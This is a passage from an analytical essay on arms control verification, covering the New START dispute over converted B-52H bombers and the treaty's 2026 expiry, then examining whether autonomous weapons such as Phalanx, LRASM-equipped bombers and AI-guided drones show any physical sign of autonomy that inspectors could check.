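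The list will be useful only as long as the Air Force keeps the fins and the numbers consistent. Scappatura and Tanter warned that the Air Force might remove the numbers from its B-52s, as it had begun to do with some transport aircraft. In late 2023 Russian media showed Tupolev-95MS bombers with blurred tail numbers, or with numbers that matched no known aircraft.

NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of New START, acknowledges that the United States kept to the treaty's limits until it expired in February 2026, so the classification probably held until then. In April 2026 the latest list in the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers project* was still the one from 2024. By then no treaty required the Air Force to keep the two kinds of bomber distinguishable, and it was free to fit or remove the fins.

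## Russia's objection, the end of the treaty and the option to reconvert

On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia had met them and questioned whether the United States had. It said the United States had reached its numbers partly by converting B-52H bombers and Trident missile launch tubes on submarines. *New START controversies* quotes the ministry as saying that, because of how the conversions were done, Russia "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of nuclear use. The wording echoes the treaty's requirement that the other side be able to confirm the results of a conversion.

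A second statement put the disputed numbers at 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers. Together these came to 97, about 12 per cent of the 800 launchers and bombers that the treaty allowed. The United States had declared all 97, and Russia did not allege that any were hidden. They disagreed about whether US mechanics had changed them enough. Russia also objected that the United States had left four missile silos out of its count by calling them "training silos", a category that does not exist in the treaty.

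Russia could object without risk to its own forces because it had converted none of its bombers. American inspectors therefore never had to decide whether a Tupolev with capped wires had been adequately converted, and the American government never had to say what evidence it would have accepted in Russia's place. According to TASS (2018), Russia reported 527 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 700, and 779 launchers and bombers in total against a limit of 800. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the United States had more launchers than Russia when the treaty was signed, so it had more to remove.

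### From a reservation to a condition

The ministry's first statement was mild, confirming Russia's commitment to the treaty and urging the United States to keep looking for "mutually acceptable solutions", as Interfax's *Moscow calls for dialogue with Washington on strategic offensive weapons* reported. The treaty was otherwise working. By then the two sides had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications and carried out 252 inspections, by the Arms Control Association's count.

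The tone hardened over the following year, as both governments began to consider whether to extend the treaty beyond February 2021, when it was first due to expire. In April 2018 Vladimir Ermakov, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that Russia would discuss an extension only once the United States had returned to full compliance. At the Helsinki summit in July, Vladimir Putin gave Donald Trump a document proposing to extend the treaty after resolving "existing problems" in its implementation, according to the Congressional Research Service. By October the ministry was calling the American position "unacceptable", as the Jersey Evening Post's *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty* (2018) reported.

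In December 2018 the Russian government set out its case in the unsigned paper that is still the main public source on the B-52H's internal changes. Unusually, it sent the paper to members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as well as to the American government, and the *Wall Street Journal* published a translation the next month. In February 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, raised the conversions again and warned that time to save the treaty was running out, according to MPR News' *Russian official* (2019).

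The complaint was useful to Russia as a bargaining chip. In the same paper, Russia answered American questions about Russian forces and argued that the treaty did not cover several of its new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The War Zone suspected that Russian officials were using the bomber complaint to soften the impact of these answers. On an issue that dated back to SALT II, Russia said it had no plans to give the latest version of the Backfire the ability to refuel in flight.

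But Russia's complaint seems to predate the ministry's first public statement about it. According to the paper, Russian inspectors had been unable to verify the result at the first exhibition of a converted B-52H in September 2015, more than two years earlier. Podvig also wrote that Russia had complained before February 2018. The United States has published no record of how it replied in those years.

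### The argument step by step

Russia's case against the bombers can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. The treaty lets a state stop counting a converted bomber only if the aircraft can no longer use nuclear weapons and the other side can confirm this.
2. At the exhibition, inspectors could see that certain parts were missing, covered or capped.
3. They could not test whether the electronics that remained would still let the aircraft use a nuclear weapon.
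4. They therefore could not confirm the result, and every B-52H converted in the same way still had to count.

The equipment inspectors were allowed to use supports the second and third steps. According to the Nautilus Institute's study of the B-52H, the treaty's Protocol let inspectors bring tape measures, torches, pocket calculators, tamper-proof seals and dosimeters, which measure radiation. The host supplied cameras and satellite positioning devices. These tools are suited to measuring a missile or checking whether an object is radioactive. A dosimeter may help show whether a nuclear weapon is present, but it cannot show whether an empty aircraft could carry one later.

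The inspectors could confirm that a switch was gone and that a plate covered the place where it had been, but they could not trace a circuit. In their study, Scappatura and Tanter compare the devices to "black boxes" whose function the inspectors knew only from their hosts' explanation. With a switch removed, the crew might still have reached the same function through another panel or through software. Nothing public suggests that the Air Force left such a route, but the inspectors had no way to rule it out.

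Russia also complained that it could not tell whether the other forty aircraft had received the same changes. This complaint was weaker, because Barksdale and Minot remained open to ordinary inspections. Each side could make up to ten of its eighteen yearly inspections at operational bases, where inspectors could read the serial numbers of designated bombers, though they could check only a sample of the fleet.

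The special rules for the B-1B, which guaranteed a yearly visit, probably did not apply to the B-52H, though Scappatura and Tanter presume they did. The agreed statement extends those rules to another type only if a state decides to convert all the nuclear bombers of that type, and the United States kept 46 nuclear B-52Hs.

The disagreement is over the fourth step, which depends on what "confirm the results" means. The phrase could be read narrowly, as entitling inspectors to check that the Americans had done the work they declared, or broadly, as entitling them to satisfy themselves that the aircraft could no longer use nuclear weapons.

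The Protocol gives some support to both readings. If the procedures "are ambiguous or do not achieve the goals" of the conversion, the owner has to hold a demonstration. The word "goals" favours the broad reading, since the goal of a conversion is to make the bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons, and removing a switch is only a means to that. But the Protocol does not require the demonstration to convince anyone. It also lets the owner choose the procedure and names no third party to decide whether it worked.

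Podvig moved between the two readings as he learned more. In April 2018 he thought that Russia "probably has a point", because a right to confirm a result seemed to imply that Russia had to agree that the procedure worked. Three days later, after a reader pointed him to the Protocol's list of permitted procedures, he added that the point might be weaker than he had thought. By May 2019, in a passage that the Nautilus Institute quotes, he believed that the American conversions were "in perfect compliance with the letter of the agreement", though he still thought that Russia's argument had some merit.

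Russia seems to have had good grounds for saying that its inspectors could not confirm by looking that a converted B-52H was incapable of using nuclear weapons. It seems to have had much weaker grounds for saying that all 41 aircraft therefore had to be counted again, because the treaty it had signed let the United States choose a conversion method of this kind. The evidence for both judgements is thin, and Scappatura and Tanter concede that their reading of the complaint may be "misplaced or simply uninformed".

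### Why the submarine tubes were a different complaint

The ministry used the same words about the Trident tubes, although the problem there was almost the reverse. The Navy disabled four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. As Podvig understood it, crews removed the gas generators that eject the missile and bolted the covers shut. An inspector can see a bolted cover, and Russia inspected the changes on one submarine, the USS *West Virginia*. But Russia worried that a crew could open the tube and put the parts back, since the tube was still large enough for a missile.

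Podvig thought it would have been more appropriate to count the sealed tubes as non-deployed launchers, which would have brought them under the ceiling of 800. His view is supported by the purpose of that ceiling, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, was to stop either side from keeping large numbers of spare launchers and bombers that it could use to break out of the treaty. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes, one of the options in the Protocol.

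He was less concerned about bombers, whose conversion he thought was "never truly irreversible". An aircraft that has to keep flying with bombs cannot be permanently altered the way a launcher can be with concrete. By putting bombers and tubes into one complaint, Russia confused its objection that it could not see enough with its objection that the conversions it saw could be reversed.

### The American reply

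The United States answered mainly that New START does not require conversions to be irreversible. Russia could use its inspections to check that the weapons stayed converted while the treaty lasted. The United States also insisted that it had followed rules Russia had agreed to.

The history of those rules helps the American case, because Russia had itself asked for cheaper and looser rules before objecting that they were loose. START had given much more detailed instructions for removing weapons from the count, and Podvig recalled that Russia had complained about their cost. As he understood it, this was one reason New START's negotiators left out the specific procedures.

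Inspectors could also have noticed if the Air Force had secretly restored a converted B-52H. It would presumably have had to put back the switch, the connectors and the box, and inspectors had already seen where these belonged. As with the B-1B, they were much more likely to catch the restoration of enough aircraft to matter militarily than the restoration of just one.

The reply is weaker against the complaint about electronics. An inspector who could not tell in 2015 whether the remaining equipment was harmless would have learned nothing more from the same capped wires in 2016. Repeated visits could show that nothing had changed since the exhibition, but Russia disputed the exhibition itself.

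In 2020 the State Department's annual compliance report found both countries in full compliance with New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This is weak evidence about the bombers, because the American government was judging its own conversions. It is stronger evidence of Russian compliance, because the Trump administration was then accusing Moscow of breaking other agreements and had no reason to be lenient.

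### What the two sides discussed

The United States and Russia came close to some kind of settlement at least once. Podvig heard that in 2017 they considered a joint statement that would record their differences without resolving them, but "something didn't work out".

By the end of 2018 the United States and Russia were discussing two American offers. One was a written declaration by a cabinet member that the United States did not intend to restore the converted B-52Hs' nuclear role. The other would have let Russian officials look more closely at the steel plates sealing the Trident tubes. Russia called these "a step in the right direction" but asked for "additional measures", and said it could consider political commitments as part of a wider settlement. According to Podvig, the offer no longer stood by May 2019.

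Neither offer dealt with the electronics. A declaration of intent is a promise about future behaviour, like the one Brezhnev read out about the Backfire in 1979, and it would have given Russia no information about the wiring. Podvig thought this mattered less than it seemed to. Because Russia was willing to consider political commitments, he thought it mostly wanted the Americans to take its concerns seriously and would probably give some ground if they did.

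A technical remedy would have been harder. The two sides could have agreed on a test showing that no current reached the place where a weapon connects, or the Air Force could have cut out the wire bundles as it did on the B-1B. No public account mentions either idea. A test would have required letting Russian officers attach instruments to the arming system of an aircraft type that the United States still used for nuclear missions, and cutting out the wires would have made the aircraft more expensive to restore. Scappatura and Tanter expect the same difficulty in any future treaty that depends on electronics, because the inspectors need to understand roughly how the equipment works and the owner wants to keep it secret.

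### From halted inspections to expiry

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. The second half of the American reply then no longer applied, since Russia could not check that the converted bombers had stayed converted.

In 2021 the two governments used the treaty's single option to extend it by five years, without settling the dispute over the 41 bombers. Russia had said for almost three years that an extension depended on resolving the dispute, so it was more willing to compromise than its statements had suggested.

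The war in Ukraine did far more damage to the treaty. In 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return, complaining that its inspectors did not have equal access to the United States. It then called off a meeting planned for that November in Egypt of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides would have discussed disputes like this one. On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia suspended its participation the next month but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

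In response, the United States stopped providing updated data on 1 March 2023 and notifications, including those about changes in the status of individual missiles and launchers, on 1 June, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). It continued to use the treaty's elimination procedures for some of the missiles it scrapped in 2024.

Without inspections and data, each side had only its satellites and other national technical means to monitor the other. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) judged that each side could probably still use these to count the other's missiles, launchers and heavy bombers with fairly high confidence. Russia already knew that there were 76 B-52Hs, but it needed to know how many were nuclear-capable, and the fins did little to help it tell them apart from space. The commission noted that a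 return to the treaty would also have let Russia pursue its complaint about the conversions.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this "sounded like a good idea", but told the *New York Times* on 8 January 2026, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty ended on 5 February without an agreement to replace it. The offer covered only the numbers, so even if Trump had accepted it, each side would still have had to trust the other's account of its bombers.

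The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* on the treaty's expiry blamed "destructive steps" by the United States for making full implementation counterproductive, and acknowledged that the core of the treaty had continued to reduce risk.

### What section 1626 permits

Congress had prepared for the end of the treaty more than a year earlier. In June 2024 the House voted 217 to 199 for a defence bill with an amendment requiring the Air Force to restore the B-52's nuclear capability, according to Exchange Monitor's *House passes NDAA sans RECA, restores B-52 nuke capabilities*. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version directing the Air Force to do so for the whole fleet, according to Defense News' *Congress wants to restore nukes on conventional B-52 bombers* (2024).

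The final law is weaker. Section 1626 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Joe Biden signed on 23 December 2024, permits reconversion but leaves the decision to the executive branch. Liang (2025), in *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*, describes this as a compromise with the Senate committee, which had wanted to require reconversion. The Nautilus Institute's article on the end of New START explains the section in the same way, but its introduction contradicts this by wrongly calling the reconversion "Congressionally-mandated".

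If the Air Force uses the authority, it has to start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by 31 December 2029. The 30 days ran out on 7 March 2026. If the Air Force had not started by then, it is unclear whether the option survives. Scappatura and Tanter, writing shortly before the expiry, presumed that the authority remained in force because the section has no end date and Congress had not repealed it. A lawyer reading the section more strictly might argue that the option lapsed in March. Congress could remove the doubt with a sentence in a later bill, and a missed start date seems unlikely to stop a president who wanted the bombers back.

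The section also does not specify whether it covers the ten converted aircraft in desert storage as well as the 30 in service. The stored aircraft would take much longer to reconvert. The Air Force needed 19 months to bring one B-52H back from storage and 22 months for another, and neither job included restoring a nuclear role.

### The price of going back

In the summer of 2024 the Air Force estimated that restoring the nuclear role of approximately 30 bombers would cost about $4.5 million, according to Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*. That is about $150,000 an aircraft. Liang applies the same sum to 40 aircraft, which would be about $112,500 each. On either figure, restoring a B-52H's nuclear role would cost less than half of the $365,000 an aircraft that the Air Force planned to spend on strakelets in the early 1980s, even before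 adjusting for inflation.

Brian Knight, a senior official in the B-52 programme office, said of reconversion that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy." He expected crews to do it during planned depot maintenance. Brigadier General Erik Quigley, who ran bomber programmes, thought the workload manageable but noted that the depot schedule was usually set two years ahead. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank linked to the Air & Space Forces Association, said that the wiring was probably still in place and that mechanics could reinstall the parts they had removed. He supported reconversion as "a hedge against future uncertainty".

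Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued in June 2024, before the Air Force published its estimate, that reconversion would cost "a great deal of money" and get in the way of the upgrades meant to keep the B-52 flying into the 2050s. The estimate is better evidence of the price, but $4.5 million can hardly cover much beyond parts and labour. It would not buy missiles, and it presumably leaves out training and certifying more crews for the nuclear mission. Smith also objected that planning the work would complicate future talks with Russia, and that objection does not depend on the price.

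These figures support Russia's complaint that the conversion was easy to reverse, but they don't show that the United States broke the treaty. They also suggest that the American side saw the reversibility as a benefit, which would explain why its negotiators offered Russia a declaration and closer inspections of steel plates while keeping the wiring.

### More bombers than missiles to fill them

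Each B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The Nautilus Institute gives a total capacity of 920 missiles for 46 aircraft and 1,520 for all 76, but it puts the number of missiles assigned to the B-52 force at about 500. The table adds the case in which the Air Force also restores the ten stored bombers.

| Nuclear-capable B-52Hs | Missiles at full load | Share that 500 missiles would fill | Missiles per aircraft if shared equally |
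|---|---|---|---|
| 46 (present force) | 920 | 54% | 10.9 |
| 76 (all active aircraft) | 1,520 | 33% | 6.6 |
| 86 (with stored aircraft) | 1,720 | 29% | 5.8 |

Twenty-five fully loaded bombers could carry all 500 missiles, so the present force of 46 already has room for nearly twice as many missiles as there are. Reconverting 30 more bombers would not by itself let the United States deliver any more warheads. The Nautilus article's claim that reconversion would "substantially expand U.S. nuclear delivery capacity" is true of the number of missiles the bombers could carry, but it is misleading because the United States does not currently have enough missiles to fill them.

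More nuclear-capable bombers would still be useful to the Air Force. It could spread the same missiles over more aircraft and bases, so that an enemy would have to destroy more targets, and it could keep the nuclear mission going while other bombers were in the depot for new engines and radars. The extra capacity could also matter later, because the Air Force is developing a new nuclear cruise missile, the AGM-181A, to replace the AGM-86B, and with no treaty in force it can buy as many as Congress will pay for. The first warhead for the new missile was due in fiscal 2027.

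### Whether any aircraft has gone back

In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, said that his command was "ready and prepared" to add capacity if ordered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). In February 2026, after the treaty expired, a spokesperson for the command repeated that it could make the entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President". TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, which reported the statement, added that the government had laid out no specific plans to change its nuclear forces.

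By December 2026, no order to reconvert the B-52Hs and no report of a reconverted aircraft had become public. This is fairly good evidence that no large programme was under way, since one would probably show up in budgets and depot schedules, but only weak evidence against the reconversion of a handful of aircraft. The spokesperson declined to comment on the force's posture, and Russia no longer receives notifications or has the right to inspect the bombers. A photograph of new fins on one of the 30 conventional-only bombers would strongly suggest that it had been reconverted, but the absence of fins means little now that the treaty has ended.

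Reconversion would also affect the allies that host these aircraft. If the Air Force restored all 30, every B-52H that landed at Tindal would be nuclear-capable, and photographers there would no longer learn anything from the fins. Nuclear-capable B-52s do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, and the Air Force moves the weapons between bases on specially assigned transport aircraft. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said in August 2024 that his government "will know" if a visiting bomber is carrying nuclear weapons. Australia and the United States have published no agreement that would let anyone else check.

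## Whether existing weapons show any physical sign of autonomy

The Russian inspectors who examined the first converted B-52H knew which parts to look for, though they doubted what the absence of those parts proved. Nobody has found a part that similarly shows whether a weapon is autonomous. Governments define autonomous weapons by what they do, and the same hardware may or may not be autonomous, depending on a setting or its software.

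### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quoted this definition when a revised version of the directive took effect. Selecting a target means picking it out from whatever else is there, and engaging it means using force against it.

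The definition in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without further input. A gun that fires by itself therefore meets the definition even if a sailor is ready to stop it. The directive also applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so a missile can fall under it regardless of which aircraft launches it.

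According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. The directive regulates the Pentagon's own developers, so its drafters did not need a definition that a foreign inspector could check. The directive may also have changed since. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

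Outside the Pentagon, the most important definition comes from a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported. The Greek news site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) gives the core of the definition as one or more weapons, possibly working together, that can identify, select and engage a target by force without human intervention. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components".

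Shortly before the text was adopted, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. This is according to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, but had not adopted them.

START counted bombers by their equipment rather than their assigned mission. A capability is usually easier to inspect than an intention. But a bomber's nuclear capability depended on connectors and wiring, while a weapon's ability to choose targets may depend on a file in its memory.

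The chair also explained when people count as having chosen the target themselves. If the planners of an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined a "specific group of targets". If they name only a class of object, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack, the weapon remains within the definition. The same missile could apparently be used in either way.

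Nigeria's delegate praised the text as "functional, and technologically neutral", according to another United Nations transcript. A neutral definition will not become obsolete when one kind of sensor replaces another. In den Bosch later told a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had wanted the definition to withstand the test of time. Neutrality is a disadvantage for an inspector, though, because the definition does not name any component that an autonomous weapon must have.

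The final text is also less useful for verification than the drafts were. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and other states weakened it, and that the group removed references to design, development and traceability. Rules about design might have given inspectors a reason to look at how a weapon was built. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

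### The B-1B and a missile that finds ships

The B-1B acquired a weapon of this general kind without structural changes. In 2017 the Air Force was preparing to test the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) from the bomber. After launch, the missile would use its own sensors to find and track targets while avoiding friendly forces. Major Jeremy Stover, who managed part of the B-1 programme, told Pawlyk that "no jet has been modified" to carry it, because the change was "part of a software update".

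Inspectors could have found the welded sleeves and missing connectors left by the nuclear conversion on any B-1B, but no feature of the aircraft would have shown them that it could launch LRASM. The Air Force could add the LRASM software to every B-1B, or remove it, without sending any of them to a depot. To check for it, inspectors would have had to read the software that controls the bomber's weapons, which the Air Force would be very unlikely to show to foreign officers.

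The missile is a better place to look because it carries the sensors. But LRASM shares its basic airframe with the conventional cruise missile that the B-1B already carried, so an observer would have to tell the two apart by details of the nose and the electronics behind it. An inspector who could do so would still not know what instructions the crew had given the missile. If the crew had assigned it one identified group of warships, people would arguably have selected the target, but if they had set it to attack any warship of a certain class in a stretch of sea, the missile would have selected the target.

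The other weapons Pawlyk listed for the B-1B show how gradually autonomy increases on a single aircraft:

- The Mk-82 and Mk-84 are plain bombs that fall where the crew drops them.
- The GBU-31 and GBU-38 are the same kinds of bomb with a tail kit that steers them to coordinates by satellite navigation.
- The GBU-54 adds a sensor that follows a laser spot, which a person shines on the target.
- The CBU-97 scatters small warheads, which use heat sensors to look for vehicles below them and fire when they detect one.

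A plain bomb has no equipment for selecting a target. Satellite-guided bombs have a computer but no sensor to detect a target. A laser-guided bomb homes only on a target that someone has marked with a laser. The warheads of the CBU-97 arguably select their own targets, although they entered service long before the present debate and use very simple electronics. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes more generally that not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence.

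The sensor is visible on some of these weapons. An inspector could see the laser kit on the nose of the bomb from a few steps away. The heat sensors of the CBU-97 are inside the casing until it opens in the air. The aircraft looks the same whichever of these weapons it carries.

### Guns and missiles with an automatic setting

Air defence weapons have had automatic modes for decades because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. Phalanx, an American naval gun, has its own radar in a white dome above the barrels. In automatic mode, the radar finds an approaching object, the computer judges from its speed and course whether it is a threat, and the gun fires. In manual mode, the radar and computer do the same work, but an operator has to give the order to fire.

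A Patriot air defence battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, which stand some distance apart. The crew in the control station can order launches themselves, or let the computer order them and step in only to stop one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Inspecting the launchers afterwards would not have shown how much of either decision the crew had left to the computer.

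A photograph shows that a ship has Phalanx, a gun known to have an automatic mode. If a treaty counted weapons by capability, as In den Bosch's reading of the UN definition suggests, it would count every Phalanx whatever its setting, just as SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type. Satellites and ordinary photographs would be enough for much of the counting.

This would no longer work if an owner wanted to keep some of the guns for manual use only. The other side would then have to tell manual guns from automatic ones, and the obvious difference is a switch position or a menu option. Normally only the crew sees it, and they can change it in seconds. Cutting the switch out, as American mechanics did with the B-52H's code-enabling switch, would be a little more durable. But the computer would still have the program that decides when to fire, and an inspector could not easily rule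 out another way of starting it.

A gun with no computer in the firing circuit would be much better evidence that a weapon is not autonomous. But the crew would have to read the radar and aim and fire the gun themselves, and they would probably be too slow to stop a modern missile. Few navies would accept a weaker defense in exchange for a visible sign.

Inspectors of automatic air defences may also need to look beyond the weapon that does the damage. The bullets that Phalanx fires have no sensors or computers, and a Patriot launcher does not decide when to launch, so examining only the bullets or launchers would reveal no sign of autonomy.

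### Fibre-optic drones and the operator's link

Some weapons carry a visible sign of human control. Since 2024 both Russia and Ukraine have used small attack drones that unwind a thin optical fibre as they fly. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, and radio jamming cannot interrupt it. The fibre is hard to see, but the drum that holds it hangs under the drone and is clearly visible in close photographs.

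The drum of fibre is good evidence that the drone can communicate with something on the ground, but it doesn't show that the drone needs to. The drone would look the same from the outside if its owner added a computer that takes over when the fibre breaks, or one that chooses the target from the start and uses the fibre only to send pictures back.

A drone's fibre-optic cable also does not show that a person is at the other end. The cable carries a sharp picture with little delay, which is as useful to a computer on the ground as to a human pilot. Software at the launch site could pick the target and steer the drone through the cable, and the drone would need no more electronics than one flown by a person. Under the UN definition, which covers combinations of components, the drone and the computer together could count as an autonomous weapon.

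The fibre drum is little better as a sign of human control than the white stripe painted on a bomber. A workshop can also replace the drum with a radio, or add a drum to a radio-controlled drone, much faster than a depot can restore a bomber. The drum's main advantage is that showing it reveals no secrets, since the enemy already knows what one looks like.

The absence of a control link is more revealing than its presence. If a drone has no fibre, no radio receiver and no other way to take commands, nobody can choose its target after launch. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons can in theory work without a constant communication link, which is part of their appeal where the enemy jams signals. But a missing link does not prove that the weapon selects its own targets, since a cruise missile without one may be flying to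 coordinates that a person chose before launch.

### Guidance modules and recovered processors

Jamming is usually strongest close to the target, so small drones often lose their radio signal near the end of an attack. Suppliers have responded with small computers that fit on an ordinary drone, such as the Skynode units Auterion has supplied to Ukraine. The pilot marks a target on the video screen, and the computer keeps the drone pointed at it if the signal fails.

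A drone used in this way is probably not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because a person picked the target. But the module already receives the camera picture, has enough computing power to follow an object in it, and controls the steering. To make it choose the object as well, the supplier would need to add software trained to recognise, say, trucks. The software might work badly, but it would not require any change to the hardware.

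An inspector could find the module by opening the drone, and sometimes without opening it, but could not tell from this which of the two programs it was running. The camera is not a useful sign either, because the pilot of a remotely piloted drone needs one to see. The processor is the only added part, and the same kind of processor may be used to navigate without satellite signals, compress video or avoid obstacles.

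In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, says that Ukrainian investigators and other experts found a Jetson Orin in the remains. This is a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for image processing and similar work in low-power devices. The drone could operate without parts for remote piloting. People had programmed it to fly to the area, and its software reportedly chose what to hit.

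The missing remote-control parts support that account more strongly than the chip does. The chip shows only that the drone had enough computing power to recognise objects. Nvidia did not design it for weapons, and the drone could have used it to navigate. The missing parts rule out a pilot making the final choice, but someone could have programmed in the petrol station's position before launch. Investigators could settle that only by recovering the software or comparing the drone's path with its instructions.

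The commentary reports the findings second-hand, and the investigators belonged to one side in the war. Even so, their evidence about the parts is easier to trust than the conclusion about the software, since another laboratory could examine the same chip. A news article notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

The larger problem for a treaty is that peacetime inspectors would need permission to open working drones, whereas the investigators had a wreck they could take apart. There would also be far more drones than bombers. If a state owned 100,000 drones with identical processors and had loaded target-selecting software on 1,000 of them, inspectors who chose 100 at random would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of those. That chance is good by the standards of the B-1B visits, but the inspectors would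 recognise the drone only if they could read its memory. After they left, the owner could load the same software on the other 99,000.

Some owners have already objected to the access this would require. Before the UN group adopted its report, Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to the UN transcript of the session. A bomber's owner could cover the secret parts of the aircraft and let inspectors see the rest, but inspectors of a drone would need to see its targeting software, which is the part its owner keeps secret.

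A limit on processing power would not reliably separate autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones either. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on radars when it picks up their signals, using only a receiver and modest electronics. An inspector who looked for advanced chips would pass the Harpy but fail a remotely piloted drone that used such a chip to steady its video.

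### Uncrewed aircraft with exchangeable software

Large uncrewed aircraft resemble bombers more closely, since they are expensive, operate from known bases and are few enough to count under a treaty. Under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the US Air Force is developing them to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in 2025.

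The Air Force has separated the aircraft from the software that flies its missions. For the prototypes, it chose companies other than the aircraft makers, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to supply that software. It also set a common standard for connecting the software to the aircraft so that it can replace one supplier's program with another's. An aircraft could fly in the morning with a program that only follows a human pilot's instructions and in the afternoon with one that searches for targets, using the same wings, sensors and weapons bay.

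Removing the B-1B's nuclear role left traces in the metal and wiring, but this standard is meant to make physical changes unnecessary. The Air Force has said that people will keep authority over the use of weapons, but an observer cannot confirm this by looking at the aircraft because it is a rule about operations and software.

The aircraft have no cockpit, which is very easy to see and might well show in a satellite image. But a pilot may still be flying them remotely, as air forces have done with armed drones for more than two decades. Software can also fly an aircraft that has a cockpit. In 2022 and 2023 it flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that looks from the ground like an ordinary two-seat fighter, through simulated dogfights while safety pilots sat in the cockpit and watched.

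A weapons bay shows that an aircraft can carry a bomb or missile, and perhaps how large, but, again, not whether a person or software decides to release it. Removing the bay would create a functionally related difference for attack in general, because the aircraft could no longer attack from it. The owner would lose remotely controlled attacks as well as autonomous ones.

Software may also connect several machines, so that one aircraft finds the target, a computer on the ground selects it and another aircraft fires. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system. Under that definition, an inspector would have to establish what each machine in the sequence does and how the machines are connected, and some of them might be ordinary office computers.

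### The candidates compared

The table puts each candidate to the four questions that applied to the bombers.

| Candidate sign | Who can see it? | Is it tied to autonomy? | How hard is it to undo? | What does checking it expose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRASM software on a B-1B | Someone who can read the aircraft's software | Partly; it lets the bomber launch the missile, which has the sensors | Software change; no structural work | The bomber's weapons software |
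| Manual setting on Phalanx or Patriot | The crew | Only for as long as they leave it there | Seconds | Little for the switch; a great deal for the program behind it |
| Fibre-optic drum on a drone | Anyone with a close photograph | No; it shows a link, not a need for one | A short workshop job | Almost nothing |
| No link of any kind | An investigator who opens the drone | Partly; it rules out a later human choice, but not a target fixed beforehand | A short workshop job | The layout of the electronics |
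| Guidance module or advanced processor | An inspector who opens the drone | Weakly; it has other uses, and simple weapons do without it | Minutes for the module, less for its software | Circuit design, and software if inspectors read it |
| Mission software on an uncrewed aircraft | A specialist with access to the code | Yes | As long as it takes to load another program | Source code and tactics |
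| No cockpit | Possibly a satellite | No; a remote pilot may be flying | Very hard | Nothing |
| No targeting sensor or processor in the whole system | An inspector at close range, sometimes after opening the weapon | Yes, if nothing outside the weapon supplies the missing parts | A bolt-on kit for some bombs; harder for others | Little for simple weapons |

Software is the best evidence of whether a weapon is autonomous, but outsiders cannot examine it without access that owners want to refuse. The signs that are easiest to see are the least informative.

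### Weapons that cannot find a target

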